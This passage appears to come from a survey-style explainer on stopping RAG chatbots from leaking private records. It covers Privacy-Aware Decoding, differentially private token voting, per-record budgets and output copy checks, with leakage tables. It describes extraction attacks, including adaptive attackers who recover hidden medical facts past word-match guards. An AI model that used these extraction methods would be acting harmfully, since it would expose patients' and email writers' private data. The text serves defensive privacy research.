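Here σ₀ is a base level, H measures the model's uncertainty from 0 to 1, t is the token's position in the answer, and p is the probability of the top token. The lead is the gap between the two highest scores, and r is 1/(1 + ln(1 + lead)), with a minimum of 0.4. For the tenth token, with H = 0.1, p = 0.6 and a lead of 1, r is 0.59, the bracket is 0.95, and σ is about 1.7 times the base level. Tokens get more noise when they come earlier in the answer or when the model is less certain.

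The method thus adds the least noise when the model is most confident, on the assumption that confident predictions are usually generic text. But a model copying a phone number is also very confident. The noise probably works mainly by keeping the model from starting to copy. In Wang and colleagues' published examples, the unprotected model repeats a patient's story, while the protected one gives a short general description of the disease. If the model did write "ring me on", the method might do little to protect the digits that follow.

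Wang and colleagues tested two small open models on the HealthCareMagic dialogues, on about 26,000 dialogues from another medical service, iCliniq, and on the Enron emails. The search supplied three records for each of 250 attacking messages, or 750 in total. The table shows how many of these records the models copied. Uniform noise means adding the same amount of noise to every token.

| Archive and model | No protection | Uniform noise | Privacy-Aware Decoding |
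|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic, Pythia-6.9B | 167 | 112 | 107 |
| HealthCareMagic, Llama 2 7B | 167 | 125 | 120 |
| iCliniq, Pythia-6.9B | 99 | 81 | 76 |
| iCliniq, Llama 2 7B | 173 | 95 | 85 |
| Enron, Pythia-6.9B | 117 | 111 | 110 |
| Enron, Llama 2 7B | 226 | 162 | 158 |

Copying fell by between 23% and 51% on the medical archives. On the emails it fell by 30% with Llama 2 but only 6% with Pythia, so much private text still leaked. Uniform noise alone produced most of the reduction. The more elaborate method kept only one to ten more records from leaking, less than the difference between repeated runs in the tests by Zeng and colleagues.

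The paper's headline result is that the number of messages that led to copying from HealthCareMagic fell from 264 to 127. But the test used only 250 messages, so 264 can't be a count of messages. Perhaps it counts copied passages. The figures for copied records don't have this problem.

Adding more noise reduces copying but makes the text less usable. Wang and colleagues control the noise with a privacy setting, ε (epsilon), and smaller values add more noise. At their standard setting of 0.2, Llama 2 still copied often. At 0.1 it copied much less, but the text became far less fluent. At 0.05 it leaked nothing, but its output was unusable.

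Quality was measured only as perplexity, and only on answers to attack messages. The protected answers often scored better than the unprotected ones, probably because patients' messages contain odd spellings and broken sentences that are hard for a language model to predict. So the test doesn't show whether an honest patient would still get correct advice. The noise might change only a word in a greeting, which is harmless, but it could also change the dose of a drug.

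### Letting the records vote

Differential privacy, on which the ε setting is based, limits how much any single record can affect the answer, whatever the attacker asks. Let D be the datastore and D′ the same datastore with one record removed or replaced. An answering system satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[answer from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer from D′ is in S] + δ

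Suppose S contains every answer that includes Marta's number, 555-0142, and D′ is the archive without her exchange. A chatbot using D′ might still produce those seven digits by chance, say in one of every ten million answers. If δ is 0 and ε is 1, adding her exchange can raise this rate to at most 2.7 in ten million. If ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000 in ten million, or one answer in 450. The real rate may be far lower than these limits.

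The term δ is an extra allowance and should be tiny. A common choice in this research is 1 in 10,000. That alone would permit 1,000 leaks in ten million answers, so in this example δ matters much more than whether ε is 1 or 2.

Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024) achieve such a limit in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* by having copies of the language model vote on each token. The software retrieves, for example, 50 dialogues and gives each to a separate copy. Each copy proposes the next token, and the software counts the proposals, adds noise to the counts and outputs the token with the highest result. Only one copy receives Marta's exchange, so her exchange can change only one of the 50 votes. Many copies may propose "tablets" in an answer about itching, but only the copy with her exchange is likely to propose "555".

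Each vote uses up some of the privacy budget, the total ε that the operator allows. When Koga and colleagues asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, their first version wrote "The Great Gatsby is a" and ran out of budget before it reached "novel".

The improved version also asks the model for the next token without giving it any records. A noisy check then tests whether roughly half the voters or more agree with that token. If they do, the software outputs it without using any of the privacy budget. Otherwise, the records seem to make a difference, so the software holds a private vote. In one test with 50 voters and a total ε of 10, 57% of the improved version's answers were correct, compared with 49% for the first version.

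The improved version mostly beat a model without retrieval once ε reached 10. But Koga and colleagues chose questions with at least 20 relevant documents, because the method is likely to fail when only a few documents contain the answer. The vote can pass on information that many records share, but not information found in only one. This protects a patient with a rare disease, but it also prevents the next patient with that disease from learning much from the archive.

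Yao and colleagues tested this method as a comparison for their random projection, using the same repeated queries.

| ε | Web text, Llama 3 8B: leaked items | Court cases, Qwen3-4B: leakage | Court cases, Qwen3-4B: answer quality (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 358 | 21.3% | 97.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.8% | 88.4 |
| 5 | 33 | 2.9% | 91.0 |
| 10 | 79 | 2.9% | 93.5 |
| 20 | 203 | 3.3% | 94.3 |

With Qwen, leakage was low at every setting and answer quality dropped only moderately. The smallest Llama model did much worse on the same court cases. Its F1 score fell from 97 to 2 when ε was 1 and was near 43 at the higher settings. On the web text, an ε of 10, a common setting in this research, still allowed 79 leaks.

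*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the privacy budget on keywords instead of whole sentences. The system writes one draft answer from each retrieved record, uses differential privacy to pick the most frequent words in the drafts, and gives only those words to the model that writes the final answer. "Rash" and "tablets" might appear in many drafts, while "Ilves" would appear in only one, so it is unlikely to reach that model.

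### Why the guarantee weakens over many questions

The guarantee from Koga and colleagues covers one answer. If an attacker asks T questions and each answer has a limit of ε, the combined limit is Tε. With an ε of 10, a hundred answers have a combined ε of 1,000, and e^1000 is so large that the limit has no practical meaning. Zhang (2026) calculates in *From One Query to Many* that even the most precise general method of combining the limits lowers this total by less than 0.0001.

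*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving each record its own privacy budget. The software draws on a record's budget only when the record is similar enough to a question to be considered for the answer, and stops using the record when its budget runs out. In the main tests, each budget covered only one question, so the combined ε stayed at 10 however many questions users asked. With this limit, the method answered 100 questions and usually beat a model without retrieval. Repeating the method by Koga and colleagues for each question needed a total ε of more than 1,000 to do as well.

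The drawback is that useful records disappear. Under Zhang's simple model, a record that matches 1% of questions has an even chance of still being available after about 70 questions. For a record that matches a quarter of questions, the chance falls to even in fewer than three. On a medical site, the dialogues about common complaints would run out first. If users kept asking the same question, only the first answer might benefit fully from the archive. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers as source material, which uses no more of the privacy budget because those answers are already protected.

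The limits also assume that one person has one record. If Marta had written to the site twenty times, an ε of 10 per record would guarantee her only an ε of 200. In the tests on medical dialogues, each conversation is a separate document, and the number belonging to the same patient is not reported. *RAG with Differential Privacy* (2024) describes its method as viable where documents are organised by individual. An operator could arrange this by merging each patient's records, but the search would then treat the longer merged record as a single item.

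An operator can also undo the guarantee by accident. Many chatbots show the sources behind an answer, and if the page displays Marta's exchange next to the protected answer, anyone can read the original. Zhang shows that differential privacy would allow the page to display an identifiable record with probability at most δ, or almost never in practice.

Researchers often report results at an ε of 10, but Zhang found no justification for this value based on how anyone would use the systems. Several of the methods start to be useful at roughly this value. In tests on medical dialogues at this setting, attackers trying to find out whether a dialogue was in the archive did about as well as guessing. An ε of 10 doesn't guarantee this result, though, because it would permit an almost perfect attack.

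### Checking the finished answer

An operator can also check the answer before the user sees it. One check compares the answer with the retrieved records and blocks long passages that match word for word. Another finds and removes names, phone numbers and email addresses. This has an advantage over ordinary redaction because the software has access to the records the model just received and can search the answer for the exact numbers in them.

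Blocking copied text does not stop a chatbot from disclosing private information in other words. Suppose the chatbot tells the stranger, "Marta Ilves came out in a rash after changing her blood pressure medicine." A copy check would pass this sentence because no long run of words matches her message, but the sentence reveals her name and her illness. An identifier check might remove her name, but the remaining details could still identify her, as they can in redacted records.

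Liu and colleagues measured this gap with invented private facts. They added a guard against runs of eight matching words or tokens to a RAG system using the Qwen3-8B model. The guard eliminated copying of 20 tokens or more, but an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt them to the answers still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts, a leak that a test for copied text alone would have missed.

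Liu and colleagues describe a method that checks the answer as it is written and goes back a few words whenever the text begins to match a protected detail. The context leakage rate with this method was still 24.3%.

Summaries and added noise have the same weakness as copy checks, because researchers have judged them mostly by how much wording the answers share with the records. But the limit set by differential privacy also applies to paraphrases as long as ε stays small, because the set S in its formula can include every way of saying that Marta Ilves has a rash.

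Only 14 of the 118 papers in the survey mainly measured what users receive, either as copied text or as leaked identifiers in the answers. Adaptive attackers recovered protected information in 38% of the studies that measured copied text and 33% of those that measured identifiers, higher shares than in any other group.
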